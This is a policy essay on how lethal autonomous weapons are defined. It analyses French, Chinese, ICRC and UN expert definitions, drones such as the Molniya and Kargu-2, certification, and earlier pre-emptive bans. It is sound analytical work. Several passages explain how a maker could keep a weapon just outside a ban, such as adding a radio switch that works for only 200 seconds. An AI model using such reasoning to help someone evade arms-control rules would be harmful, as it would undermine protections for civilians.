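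If the drone had hit a tank, Russia could have argued that its soldiers selected the target, the station, and that the software chose only where to hit it. Under the definition that Cottier uses, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a specific group of targets that a person has chosen, and four tanks on one forecourt look like such a group. This defence is harder to make under the ICRC's definition, which counts searching for and identifying a target as part of "select". It would also fail if the software would attack any propane tank it detected on the way, but nobody has published enough of the code to show whether it would.

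### What wreckage and video can show

Video of a drone strike doesn't show whether someone approved the target by tapping a screen a few seconds earlier. Kallenborn said of Libya that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Another drone filmed the Bumblebee's attack at Borysivka, and the footage would have looked the same if the software, rather than a person, had picked the warehouse.

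Investigators can learn more from wreckage about a drone's parts than about whether a person approved the strike, because a drone that waits for approval may carry the same camera, radio and processor as one that doesn't. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine has linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, and they don't all use it for the same job. The stored software can reveal much more, but the explosion may destroy it and the attacker may have encrypted it. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that Russia had left the modules unencrypted. Investigators usually can't examine the launch order or the operators' recordings, or question the operators, because these normally stay with the attacker.

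Outside investigators can therefore answer some of these questions more easily than others. They can often establish that nobody could have recalled a drone by radio by checking it for an antenna. They need its software to learn whether it selected its own target, and both the software and the order to learn whether it left its framework of use.

A correct finding can soon be out of date, because a software update can turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. Suppose an army owns 1,000 drones whose software requests an operator's approval before each attack. Engineers change one setting so that the software treats ten seconds of silence as approval, and load the new version onto every drone overnight. By morning, all 1,000 drones are autonomous weapons in the broad sense, with no change to their hardware.

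The Molniya has changed almost this quickly. *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* (Kohanets) describes an earlier version that could lock onto a target automatically. Ukrainians had intercepted its video, so it must still have had a transmitter. Russia began testing the self-targeting version in May 2026, and Beskrestnov described mass use two months later. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since The Decoder reports that one Ukrainian guidance module costs $50 to $100, and Jetson Orin modules start at $249.

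### The weapons compared

In the table, "no sign" means that published accounts describe no such ability, which is weaker than proof that it is absent.

| Weapon | Does it select and engage without an operator? | Can it alter its framework of use? | Can the side that launched it stop it? | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval mine | Yes, read literally; the French committee calls it simple automation | No | Usually not | French Ministry of Defence, for the classification |
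| Phalanx | Yes, in automatic mode | No | Yes, but perhaps not before the first burst | Cottier, for this class of weapon |
| Harpy | Yes, against radars | No sign | Unknown | Rešlová |
| Kargu-2 | The maker says it can; unproven in Libya | No sign | Unknown; not by radio if the link is down | Rešlová; The Independent |
| Bumblebee | No, in the attack at Borysivka | No sign | Not after the link fails | VTC News |
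| Hornet | Probably; unknown whether anyone approves targets | No sign | Unknown | Teslova |
| Molniya, AI version | Probably, near a place that people chose | No sign | Not by radio | Meduza |

The Harpy and the Phalanx are enough to show that weapons in service meet the broad definition, without relying on the cases in Libya or Zaporizhzhia. Those cases matter because the targets were, or may have been, people or places full of people.

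No weapon in the table is known to meet the French committee's definition of LAWS. The Molniya is the one with the most evidence available, and that evidence suggests it does not meet the definition. People set its course, loaded its terrain images and trained it to recognise particular objects. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a preprogrammed tool that had learned to follow certain objects in virtual reality. Ukrainian officials who read the code would have had good reason to publicise a drone that rewrote its own list of targets, but the accounts of what they found include nothing like that.

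Some descriptions make existing weapons sound closer to the narrow category than they are. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote of the MS001, another Russian drone with an Nvidia module, "It doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks." According to International Business Times, the drone adjusts its flight path, exchanges data with others in its group and compensates when some of them are lost. A weapon can do this kind of replanning without altering its framework.

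The answer is less clear for definitions that depend on whether people can stop the weapon. The side that launches a Molniya without an antenna cannot recall it by radio, although Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian defenders shot one down. Like the valley drone built without a radio, it seems to meet the literal condition in France's 2016 paper. It may also have three of the five features on China's list: lethality, autonomy and impossibility of termination. But software that looks for propane tanks is not indiscriminate, at least by design, and there is no public evidence that the Molniya learns in flight.

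## Why do many military experts call these weapons hypothetical?

When military experts call a fully autonomous weapon in the narrow sense "hypothetical", they may mean that nobody has built one, that nobody can, or that nobody would want to. Each claim needs different evidence. A single crude prototype would show that people can build such a weapon, but it would be little evidence that any army would buy one.

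*Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), published by the French National Assembly, collects many of these opinions from about thirty hearings with officers, officials, engineers, lawyers and campaigners. Some witnesses said that LAWS already existed. Others said that they did not exist and could not, given the state of technical knowledge, and others again that they did not exist but could appear in the medium term. De Ganay and Gouttefarde adopted the last view.

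### Has nobody built one?

The French Ministry of Defence's joint doctrine centre likewise writes that even fully autonomous systems confined to protecting life and property are conceptually possible but "yet to be invented". The ministry's ethics committee also treats LAWS as weapons that do not yet exist, but thinks that people could design, make and use them in the medium term.

The deputies' argument is less consistent, because they use two standards. They define LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The drone in the valley would meet that definition. But they also write that LAWS correspond only to the top level of a six-level scale by Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy's research centre. At that level, the machine chooses its route, recognises and selects its targets and fires, and people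 can stop it only by destroying it.

De Ganay and Gouttefarde then exclude several existing weapons. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea, can detect a target and fire without human intervention, but they exclude it because it cannot move and because it fires only under conditions that people programmed in advance. They exclude the Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, because these respond automatically to a known threat and cannot adapt to changes in their surroundings. Yet they also report that almost all specialists agree that existing weapons have no autonomy in firing, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the sentry gun. They could reply that firing under preset conditions is only automation, but that would also exclude the valley drone, which fires under such conditions.

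Berthier's top level may no longer be hypothetical. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, software on the AI version of Russia's Molniya drone picks the final target, and nobody can take back control by radio. That comes close to his description, at least for the last part of the flight. It does not refute the ethics committee's claim, because nobody has shown that the drone can change its own rules of operation. So whether "nobody has built one" was still true in 2026 depends on which narrow feature the speaker means.

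In a more recent and more cautious report to the National Assembly, *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, Pribetich (2026) writes that strictly fully autonomous systems remain limited and that people still debate whether they exist operationally. He gives no example, and he was reporting on his own proposal for a binding treaty, which gave him a reason to stress how fast the technology was advancing. His wording is weak evidence that such a weapon exists, but it shows that a flat denial no longer seemed safe to him.

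### Would a commander want one?

The most common argument that nobody would want such a weapon is that commanders need to keep control. Officials from the French defence ministry's strategy directorate told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that no state could let a weapon escape its control. Berthier said no commander in any army would accept a machine whose objectives he could not decide and limit. The deputies concluded that armies wanted neither Rambo, a soldier who ignores the rules of engagement, nor Terminator.

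In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) argues that a weapon that could set its own rules would be unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless". He sat on the ethics committee and directed the defence ministry's Institute for Strategic Research. A commander who sends a drone into a valley may also be sending infantry along the ridge beside it, and she can do so only if she knows that the drone will stay in the valley. She also has to answer for whatever it hits. The ethics committee feared that giving a machine the task of opening fire could damage cohesion among soldiers.

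The usual reply is that delegating decisions to machines brings a military advantage. The committee itself describes missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and swarms of small armed drones, both of which could leave people too little time to respond. The deputies add that aircraft may lose their communications when they first enter defended airspace, and that nobody can keep a link to a vehicle deep in the sea. Gérard de Boisboissel, an engineer at the Saint-Cyr research centre, told them that lethal weapons with some supervised autonomy in firing would inevitably appear in the coming decades, because they react faster than people and don't tire.

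But these pressures mostly favour weapons that act within limits people have set, without waiting for human approval of each action. A ship's gun may have to shoot down forty drones in a minute, but it does not need to be able to add fishing boats to its list of targets. Most of the reply therefore supports what the French committee calls partially autonomous weapons (PALWS), which nobody in this debate considers hypothetical.

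A commander has a reason to want a more autonomous weapon only when her orders go out of date and she cannot send new ones. Suppose she flies 100 drone missions against an enemy column in a valley where jamming blocks new orders, and in 30 of them the column drives out of the search area she set. A drone that stays inside that area finds the column in the other 70 missions. A drone that can change the search area finds the column in 25 of the 30 missions and attacks civilian vehicles by mistake in the other five.

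The second drone brings 25 more successes and five wrongful attacks. Setting the law aside, she would prefer it only if she thought a wrongful attack was less than five times as bad as a success was good. If the software instead made 15 successful attacks and 15 wrongful ones, she would have to think a wrongful attack was less bad than a success was good, which few commanders would accept. If nobody knows the error rate, she can't make the comparison, and this is the best argument for calling such a weapon useless. Armies can accept not knowing which radar a Harpy will hit because they know what kind of target it hits and roughly how often it fails.

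She could instead permit a limited pursuit in the order itself. That would recover much of the gain without giving the software any power over its own limits, but it would not cover cases that nobody thought to put in the order.

Not everyone would weigh a wrongful attack as heavily as she does. The specialists whom the deputies heard could imagine terrorists using these weapons, or a retreating army leaving them behind to slow the enemy, much as it might leave a minefield. The French Ministry of Defence's committee sees no reason to assume that terrorist groups or certain states will refrain from using them, even where their own troops could be at risk, and it calls the use of such weapons against French soldiers or civilians "likely". The French evidence therefore supports only the claim that an army with a working chain of command, and courts to answer to, would not want them.

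The retreating army wants a weapon that it need not supervise and may be unable to stop, but it has no use for one that rewrites its own rules. Ordinary armies already accept weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells and mines. The command argument is therefore convincing about weapons that change their framework of use, but much less so about weapons that people cannot stop.

Some experts also seem to change their minds about whether anyone wants these weapons, probably because they use the term in different senses. Jeangène Vilmer begins his article by saying that LAWS promise "unparalleled operational advantages" and that China and Russia appear to be putting tremendous resources into them. Later he says that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon. Both statements can be true if he means the broad sense at the start and the narrow one later. The roboticist Raja Chatila told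 the French deputies that it would insult soldiers to think LAWS could replace them. But according to Cottier's summary of a Council of Europe hearing in November 2021, Chatila said there that these weapons might become widespread because of their enormous military advantage.

### Can anyone certify a weapon that changes?

Engineers test a weapon and an authority certifies it before soldiers use it. The French Ministry of Defence's committee says that confidence in a system depends on this process and on the assurance that the system does only what its designers intended. A weapon that changes while in use undermines that assurance.

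To be 95% confident that its drone makes a wrongful attack less than once in 1,000 attacks, an army would need about 3,000 test attacks without a wrongful one, in conditions like those the drone will meet in war. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials would be 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3,000.

If the software updates itself after every mission, each new version starts with no test attacks of its own. Engineers can count earlier versions' attacks only if they can show that the update did not raise the error rate, which is what they were trying to measure. Simulation can supply 3,000 trials quickly, but only for situations that somebody has put into the simulator.

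The committee suggests, as an example of good practice, keeping machine learning off-line so that people keep control over the data and changes to the system. However, its guideline on learning during a mission allows for exceptions.

One objection is that armies at war use weapons they have barely tested. The US Navy had hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads before the United States entered the Second World War. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and submarine crews had to use it for well over a year before the navy fixed its main faults. More recently, Russia rushed the AI version of the Molniya into reported mass use, and Ukraine tested its own system on real targets in Crimea. None of these militaries waited for the kind of assurance the French committee describes.

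This reply shows that such a weapon could be used in war without certification, but not that it would be worth having. Mark 14 torpedoes shared the same design faults, so crews could report a pattern and engineers could eventually correct it. A weapon that keeps changing may have a different fault by the time engineers receive the report.

An army could also certify the drone's limits without certifying the software that learns. Engineers might fit a simple, separate device that locks the missiles whenever the drone is outside the box, and test that device thoroughly. The recognition software could then keep changing without allowing an attack outside the box. But the drone could no longer exceed its geographical limits, which would make it more like a PALWS. An army that tries to make a rule-changing weapon safe enough to certify will tend to remove the ability that put it in the narrow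 category.

### Can machines handle what nobody foresaw?

At the Council of Europe hearing, according to Cottier, Chatila said that LAWS could not adapt to unforeseen circumstances and that nobody could predict how a battle would unfold. Jeangène Vilmer told the same hearing that legal decisions in war depended on context, which machines could not yet judge. The French ethics committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with the build of an adult and the features of a child. Soldiers do not always make the same decision in this situation, so engineers have no agreed answer to program. Pribetich wrote in June 2026 that no AI system could yet reliably reproduce human judgement in complex combat.

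The difficulty depends on the environment. De Ganay and Gouttefarde expect autonomy to develop fastest in the air, at sea and under water, where the surroundings are fairly uniform, and more slowly on land, especially in towns, where civilians and combatants mix.

All this concerns how well a machine would perform, not whether anyone can build it. The fleet of drones that lowered its own recognition threshold needed only a simple update rule, and letting software redraw the box would not take much more. A drone that redraws its box badly, for example by following a convoy of harvesters into the next valley, still meets the French committee's definition of LAWS.

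The argument is stronger under the British definition, because a machine that understands its commander's intentions would be much harder to build. But a commander might be glad to have one, because it would do what she wanted even when she worded her order badly. An expert who says both that nobody can build a fully autonomous weapon and that nobody would want one may be relying on the British definition for the first claim and the French one for the second.

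Some of the deputies' witnesses made a stronger claim, that a machine never really decides anything. Patrick Bezombes, a senior armaments engineer and former deputy director of the joint doctrine centre, had written that a machine only executes instructions that people programmed. Éric Trappier, the head of the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, told them that even a decision a machine makes alone results from human programming, although he allowed that the machine could malfunction. If this made fully autonomous weapons impossible, no advance in engineering could change that. But this is another form of the objection that self-modification is an oxymoron, and the same answer applies, that people can make a change possible without knowing what it will be.

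The claim that machines can't adapt to the unforeseen is now hard to defend in software. By 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor) could complete programming work that takes a skilled person hours. They revise their plans when a step fails. They also write and run new code, so a program that adds to its own instructions is no longer unusual.

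This is good evidence that a machine can work out what to do in a case its developers never described, but much weaker evidence that a weapon could, because the agents work under easier conditions.

| | An agent repairing a program | A drone choosing a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | It can run a test and see the result in seconds | It may never receive any sign of what it hit |
| Mistakes | It can usually undo a change and try again | Nobody can undo a missile strike |
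| Information | The relevant code is mostly there to read | Smoke, trees and distance hide much of the scene |
| Opposition | Usually nobody is trying to deceive it | The enemy uses camouflage, decoys and jamming |
| Computing power | It can use a large model in a data centre | Under jamming, it has only the computer on board |
| Checking | A person can review the work before using it | Nobody reviews the choice before impact |

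Some of these differences may shrink, because engineers can make capable models small enough for a drone, and a fleet can record its attacks so that people can label the mistakes later. Others come from war itself. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will change what the software sees, and no test can settle whether killing a busload of passengers would be excessive.

A high average score is also less useful in a weapon than in a coding agent. A programmer can discard the one attempt in ten that fails, but if a drone chooses the wrong vehicle one time in ten, people find out only after it has attacked.

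The technology argument therefore shows that such weapons are less attractive, not that they are impossible. A commander can write the changes she foresees into her order. Letting the software change its own rules would help her only in situations nobody foresaw, and nobody will have tested the software in those situations.

### Do states say "hypothetical" to protect their own weapons?

Critics suspect that governments reserve the word "autonomous" for a machine nobody has so that they can renounce it while building something close to it. Jeangène Vilmer raises this charge against his own committee and calls the concern legitimate. By rejecting weapons that nobody ever wanted, he says, France might be legitimising the partially autonomous weapons (PALWS) that armies do want. He lists several existing weapons that could count as PALWS, including the Turkish Kargu-2, the drone at the centre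 of the dispute over Libya. The French terms could therefore allow France to use, under certain conditions, a weapon that newspapers called a killer robot.

There is documentary evidence of a motive for defining these weapons narrowly. De Ganay and Gouttefarde write that a broad reading of "lethal" and "autonomous" could lead to a ban on existing systems that France relies on for part of its defence. They also say that the debate about LAWS should not get in the way of French work on military AI. Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing deputy on the same inquiry, thought it somewhat contradictory to call for limits on LAWS while promoting that work. He warned that doing both could make the international negotiations France had started look like a delaying tactic or a formality.

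Jeangène Vilmer replies that the committee wanted intellectual rigour and did not mean to approve of anything. He says that the legitimacy of a PALWS depends on meeting a list of conditions, and that separating the two categories directs attention to the weapons that matter. He accepts that some states have used the difficulty of defining LAWS as an excuse to obstruct the talks. In his evidence to the deputies, he also accused some participants of keeping terms ambiguous to bias the debate, and complained that the phrase "killer robots" cast doubt on weapons already in wide use. The deputies report that other witnesses claimed large technology companies were funding campaigns for a ban to distract the public from their own contested products.

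Nobody has yet produced a drone that rewrites its own framework of use, and France's interest in protecting its weapons doesn't change that. The interest matters more to the choice of definition, because no discovery could show that the narrow definition is correct.

Defenders of the narrow usage say it comes from military ideas of command. Officers work in an organisation that runs on orders, so "fully autonomous" suggests to them something that has left the chain of command. This probably explains why many officers use the phrase that way without any thought of protecting a weapons programme. But American officers also work in a chain of command, and their department uses the broad definition. Military ideas of command explain why armies would reject a weapon that ignores its orders, but not why a government should reserve the word "autonomous" for that weapon.

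A better test of a government's good faith is which rules it will accept for weapons that fall below its threshold. In a 2022 working paper, a group of European countries proposed to renounce fully autonomous weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. According to Cottier, the paper also proposed that, for other weapons with autonomous features, people would have to approve any substantial change to a mission's parameters and be able to deactivate the weapon if necessary. These rules go well beyond renouncing something imaginary, but the paper adds "unless technically not feasible", which a government could stretch to cover a drone whose signal is being jammed.

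Even a sincere government could end up with the weapons that critics fear. Pribetich calls the French dividing line too formal and argues that states could build weapons just below it while keeping the ability to switch quickly to a higher degree of autonomy, and that in a war they would be bound to do so. He compares this, with reservations, to countries that stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. The comparison is imperfect partly because a country that wants a bomb has to obtain fissile material, which takes time and may attract attention, whereas turning a PALWS into a LAWS might require only new software.

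## Can a definition be so narrow that it covers nothing?

States can more easily keep a weapon just outside a definition that requires several conditions at once. China's list has five: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing, and evolution (learning that goes beyond what people expected). If a weapon must meet all five, each added condition can exclude weapons but never bring more in, and a designer can avoid the definition by building a weapon that fails to meet just one.

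Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible combinations.

| What a weapon must have | Combinations covered, out of 32 |
| --- | --- |
| Lethality | 16 |
| Lethality and autonomy | 8 |
| Those two and impossibility of termination | 4 |
| Those three and indiscriminate killing | 2 |
| All five | 1 |
| Lethality, autonomy and at least one of the other three | 7 |

Some combinations are more common than others, so these figures are not counts of weapons. The last two rows use the same five features, but the second-to-last covers much less because it joins all five with "and".

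The wording also changes what a maker has to do to escape a ban. Suppose a radio switch costs $200 per drone, freezing the learning software costs $1,000, and software that reliably spares civilians costs $50,000. The maker can escape a ban on weapons with all five features by paying for only the radio switch, but has to pay for all three changes, or $51,200, to escape the rule in the last row.

Read literally, China's list may cover no possible weapon, because it requires that the weapon can't be stopped, yet an enemy can shoot most weapons down and every battery runs out. A sensible reader would count only ways of stopping the weapon that its own side controls. Even then, the list oddly requires a weapon that learns and also kills regardless of target. Such a weapon has nothing to learn about choosing targets, so it would have to learn something else, such as how to evade air defences.

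A definition that covers no existing weapon can still be sound, because someone may later build a weapon that fits it. But it is flawed if manufacturers can keep their weapons outside it without making them any safer.

### An off switch that works for 200 seconds

Suppose a company builds an armed drone that attacks any person or vehicle it finds, needs no operator, and learns new ways to attack as it flies. Nobody can stop it after take-off, so it has all five of China's features. The company then adds a radio switch that can stop the drone from up to 10 kilometres away. The drone flies straight out at 50 metres per second, so the switch works for the first 200 seconds of a 40-minute flight, or about 8%. The drone starts looking for targets at 15 kilometres, where it is out of the switch's range and nobody can stop it.

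China's third feature requires that there be "no way to terminate the operation" once it has started. The radio gives people 200 seconds in which to stop the drone, so the drone now has only four of the five features, and a ban on weapons with all five would not cover it. It may also lack a second feature, because China defines autonomy as the absence of human control "during the entire process". The drone fails that definition if the phrase means that people have no control at any moment, but meets it if the phrase means only that they lack control at some moments.

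The drone is not acceptable by China's standard either, because people cannot suspend it "at any time". The drone fits neither of the two categories that China proposed for autonomous weapons.

A drafter could close the loophole by asking whether people can still stop the weapon when it is about to attack. Under that wording, every munition in its last seconds and many drones under jamming would also have the third feature. This would do little harm in a definition that requires all five, because those weapons would still lack some of the other features.

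Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, criticises China's threshold on similar grounds in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He calls it "remarkably narrow" and points out that weapons below it could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or to take feasible precautions, especially in cluttered surroundings. He adds that partial human involvement makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a wrongful attack. That difficulty arises with partly autonomous weapons under any definition, so it is a weak argument against China's.

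### What a ban on all five features would add to the law

Armed forces already violate the principle of distinction if they use a weapon that kills regardless of target. This is true even in a desert with no civilians, because the weapon would also attack enemy soldiers who had surrendered. Every weapon with all five features kills this way, so a ban on using such weapons would forbid hardly any attack that the law now permits.

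A ban could still add something if it covered building, stockpiling or selling the weapon. China's original proposal did not. The Chinese delegation stressed that its ban would be "limited to use only", according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China's 2022 paper takes the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model, which forbids transfers as well as use, so the later proposal may go a little further. A specific ban would also make it harder for a government to argue that its weapon is not indiscriminate.

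On the day China announced its proposal in 2018, its air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent because the ban would not cover a swarm that chose its targets with any care. Critics objected to this gap. According to an article on the website Lawfare, banning weapons with these five features could be a symbolic act that implicitly legitimised developing others.

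Critics made the same charge against the French ethics committee, but the committee set detailed conditions for weapons that fall short of its definition. China's paper requires acceptable weapons to remain under human control at all times and comply with IHL. These conditions are strict as written, but the paper lets each country decide on its own measures and how to carry them out.

### Is China's list closed?

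One reply to the critics is that China never said a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Its paper says the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons should include, but are "not limited to", the five. This could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, in which case the drone with the short-range switch might qualify. It could also mean that an unacceptable weapon must have all five and perhaps others, which could make the category even narrower.

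A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, supports the narrower reading. It says that, in China's view, unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The next paragraph of China's paper also supports this reading, because it proposes a legal instrument against weapons with "all of the five".

Strictly, though, China states in that paragraph that having all five features is sufficient for a ban, not that it is necessary. It could therefore propose banning other weapons without contradicting itself. It also asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so the list was apparently unfinished. China seems to have left room for other bans while committing itself only to banning weapons with all five features.

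China's *Working paper* (2025), written for the meeting of the CCW parties that November, supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" but neither mentions the five features nor offers another definition. The omission is only weak evidence that China has dropped the list, because much of the paper is about mine clearance and the convention as a whole. In his post for the Lieber Institute, Mako says that China's contributions to the experts' 2025 sessions kept the same threshold.

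He also reports that China supports a binding treaty only once states have agreed on what it would cover. By November 2026 China was among the states that backed or were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian. A protocol that banned only the five-feature weapon would barely restrict China, but one that used the experts' broader characterisation could restrict it much more.

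### Missile defence, and the opposite fault

China's paper reasonably cautions that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. If states banned every autonomous weapon in the broad sense, navies would have to turn off the automatic mode of guns such as the Phalanx, and sailors might die as a result.

But adding any one of China's last three conditions to lethality and autonomy would be enough to exclude the Phalanx, because its operators can switch it off, it fires only at objects that meet preset criteria, and it does not learn in use. China's paper suggests another solution when it asks the experts to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people.

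Broad definitions have the opposite fault, because they cover naval mines and ship-defence guns, which few governments mean to ban, so drafters have to add exceptions. The American think tank CNAS (2021) says US weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades. One of its examples is a missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that people had selected. Each submunition would then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on whether choosing the group counts as choosing the target. The experts tried to settle that question with their phrase about a "specific group of targets".

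Exceptions can also leave a definition covering nothing. If a treaty exempted all "defensive" weapons, a government could use the word for a drone that patrolled its border and attacked whoever approached. Starting with a broad definition still helps, because a government has to ask for an exception and defend it in front of others, whereas under China's list a maker can avoid the definition by adding a radio. But where states decide by consensus, a government can withhold its agreement until it gets its exception.

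The experts' final characterisation has some of both faults. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that it covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The older wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, Sari argues, networked sensors and computers might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to put them through the legal reviews required for weapons.

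The looser wording can cover a weapon whose functions are split between machines, an advantage that Sari does not mention. If a designer puts the recognition software in a tower and leaves only selection and firing to the drone, neither machine does everything in the definition, but together they do.

In the wording that EJIL: Talk! quotes, the characterisation is still cumulative, so a system counts only if it can identify a target, select it *and* attack it with fatal results. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies that observed the talks, reports that the experts could not agree in September 2025 on whether to require all three functions. If all three are required, a maker might have an operator confirm that the objects on a screen are tanks, let the software decide which to hit and when, and then claim that the weapon falls outside the definition because a human did the identifying.

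Even a very broad definition of autonomous weapons leaves out some dangerous systems. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, gives the example of decision-support software, which may not count as an autonomous weapon because people remain in charge, but whose use could greatly increase civilian deaths.

### Three designs for a prohibition

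States could ban weapons that have all five features. They could instead ban attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, as the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 does. Or they could define autonomous weapons broadly, ban some of them and restrict the rest. The ICRC favours the last approach. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

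The table applies each design on its own terms, leaving aside what existing law already forbids.

| Weapon | Ban on all five features | Ban by effect | Broad category, with the ICRC's grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Outside the ban | Permitted over open sea | Permitted with restrictions |
| The drone in the valley | Outside the ban | Depends on what the commander can foresee and limit | Permitted with restrictions |
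| Drone that attacks anyone carrying a rifle, with software that never changes | Outside the ban | Depends on whether hunters or police may be nearby | Prohibited |
| Fleet that lowers its own recognition threshold | Outside the ban | Prohibited unless something caps its errors | Prohibited if it counts as unpredictable |
| Indiscriminate drone with the short-range off switch | Outside the ban | Prohibited | Prohibited |
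| Weapon with all five features | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban by effect removes the incentive to add a useless off switch, because a radio that works for 200 seconds doesn't help anyone predict what the drone will hit half an hour later. It also allows the same weapon in one place and forbids it in another. This suits governments that think the danger lies in how people use weapons. The United States (2020) suggested asking whether concerns about autonomous weapons were about the type of weapon or its use.

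For the fleet, the test would depend on how far the error rate can rise. At launch, the rate is 1%, which means about 10 wrongful hits. If learning can raise it without limit, the commander can neither foresee nor limit the harm. If engineers cap it at 2%, she can expect at most about 20 wrongful hits. The effects would then be foreseeable and limited, but hitting those 20 vehicles could still make the attack unlawful.

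A ban based on a weapon's effects may add as little to existing law as a ban on the five-feature weapon, because the December draft forbids only effects that people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". Such a ban is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because it depends on what a commander could foresee and states mostly review their own weapons.

The broad design with grades is the only one of the three that clearly goes beyond existing law. A drone that attacks riflemen on a front line with no civilians might comply with the principle of distinction, but the ICRC would still prohibit it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. That is right if distinction is the only ground for a ban. Supporters of the ICRC's rule therefore need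 another argument, such as the moral objection to letting software select people to kill.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) also wants a broad characterisation, with prohibitions and positive obligations set within it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the president of the November 2026 Review Conference described the next two years' work similarly, saying it would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. This approach leaves the hardest choices open, including how unpredictable a weapon must be before states prohibit it.

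### From part of a definition to a fault in the design

A weapon with an off switch falls outside the prohibited category on China's list. The experts' December draft covers weapons with or without an off switch, but the lack of one counts against the state that owns the weapon. The draft treats self-modification the same way.

As a result, correcting one fault no longer exempts a weapon from the rules about the others. The company's drone was already a LAWS before it added the short-range radio, and the switch doesn't work when the drone attacks, so it hardly satisfies a requirement for timely deactivation. If the company also fits a timer that destroys the drone after 40 minutes, it can claim to comply, because the draft also accepts self-destruction. But the drone still kills indiscriminately, so the draft prohibits using it.

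The drawback is that the rules on these two features become weaker. China proposed an outright ban, though on a weapon that probably nobody wants, whereas under the draft states only "should" take precautions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text that states adopted in September 2026 is also non-binding. The text does use "must" in places, but Turkey stated for the record that it understood the word to reflect only obligations that states already had, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

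Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of design and development from the final report. The removal matters for both features because a commander can shorten a mission or choose an emptier valley, but she cannot add a radio receiver to a drone that its engineers built without one.

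## Can states ban a weapon before it exists?

A rule about how engineers design a weapon has to bind governments before the weapon reaches a commander. For a weapon that can change its own framework of use, the rule has to bind them before anyone has built one. International law allows this because treaties are promises about future conduct, and governments can promise not to use a weapon that doesn't exist yet. They have tried to ban weapons this early, or come close, with bombs dropped from the air, nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers.

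### Bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Armies had used balloons for observation for about a century. In 1849 Austrian forces had floated unmanned balloons carrying bombs towards Venice, to little effect, but nobody had a working bomber. The words about new methods meant that the ban also covered aeroplanes, although the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

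But the declaration lasted only five years, a limit that Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for. He said balloonists could not aim, so their bombs would fall on bystanders, whereas the crew of some future aircraft might strike precisely and shorten a war. By the time governments renewed the declaration in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying. Germany, France and Russia did not join, and the declaration applied only in wars between its parties. Italy, which was not a party either, dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

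### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union already had warheads, rockets and satellites, and in 1962 the Americans had exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. As far as anyone has shown, neither country had put one in orbit. The treaty therefore banned a new combination of existing parts, as would a ban on drones whose software can redraw their own search areas.

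The Soviet Union soon built a weapon just outside the definition. Its missile would carry a warhead into low orbit and brake before completing a full orbit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the programme in November 1967 and said it did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not make a full orbit. The Soviet Union kept these missiles in service until the early 1980s.

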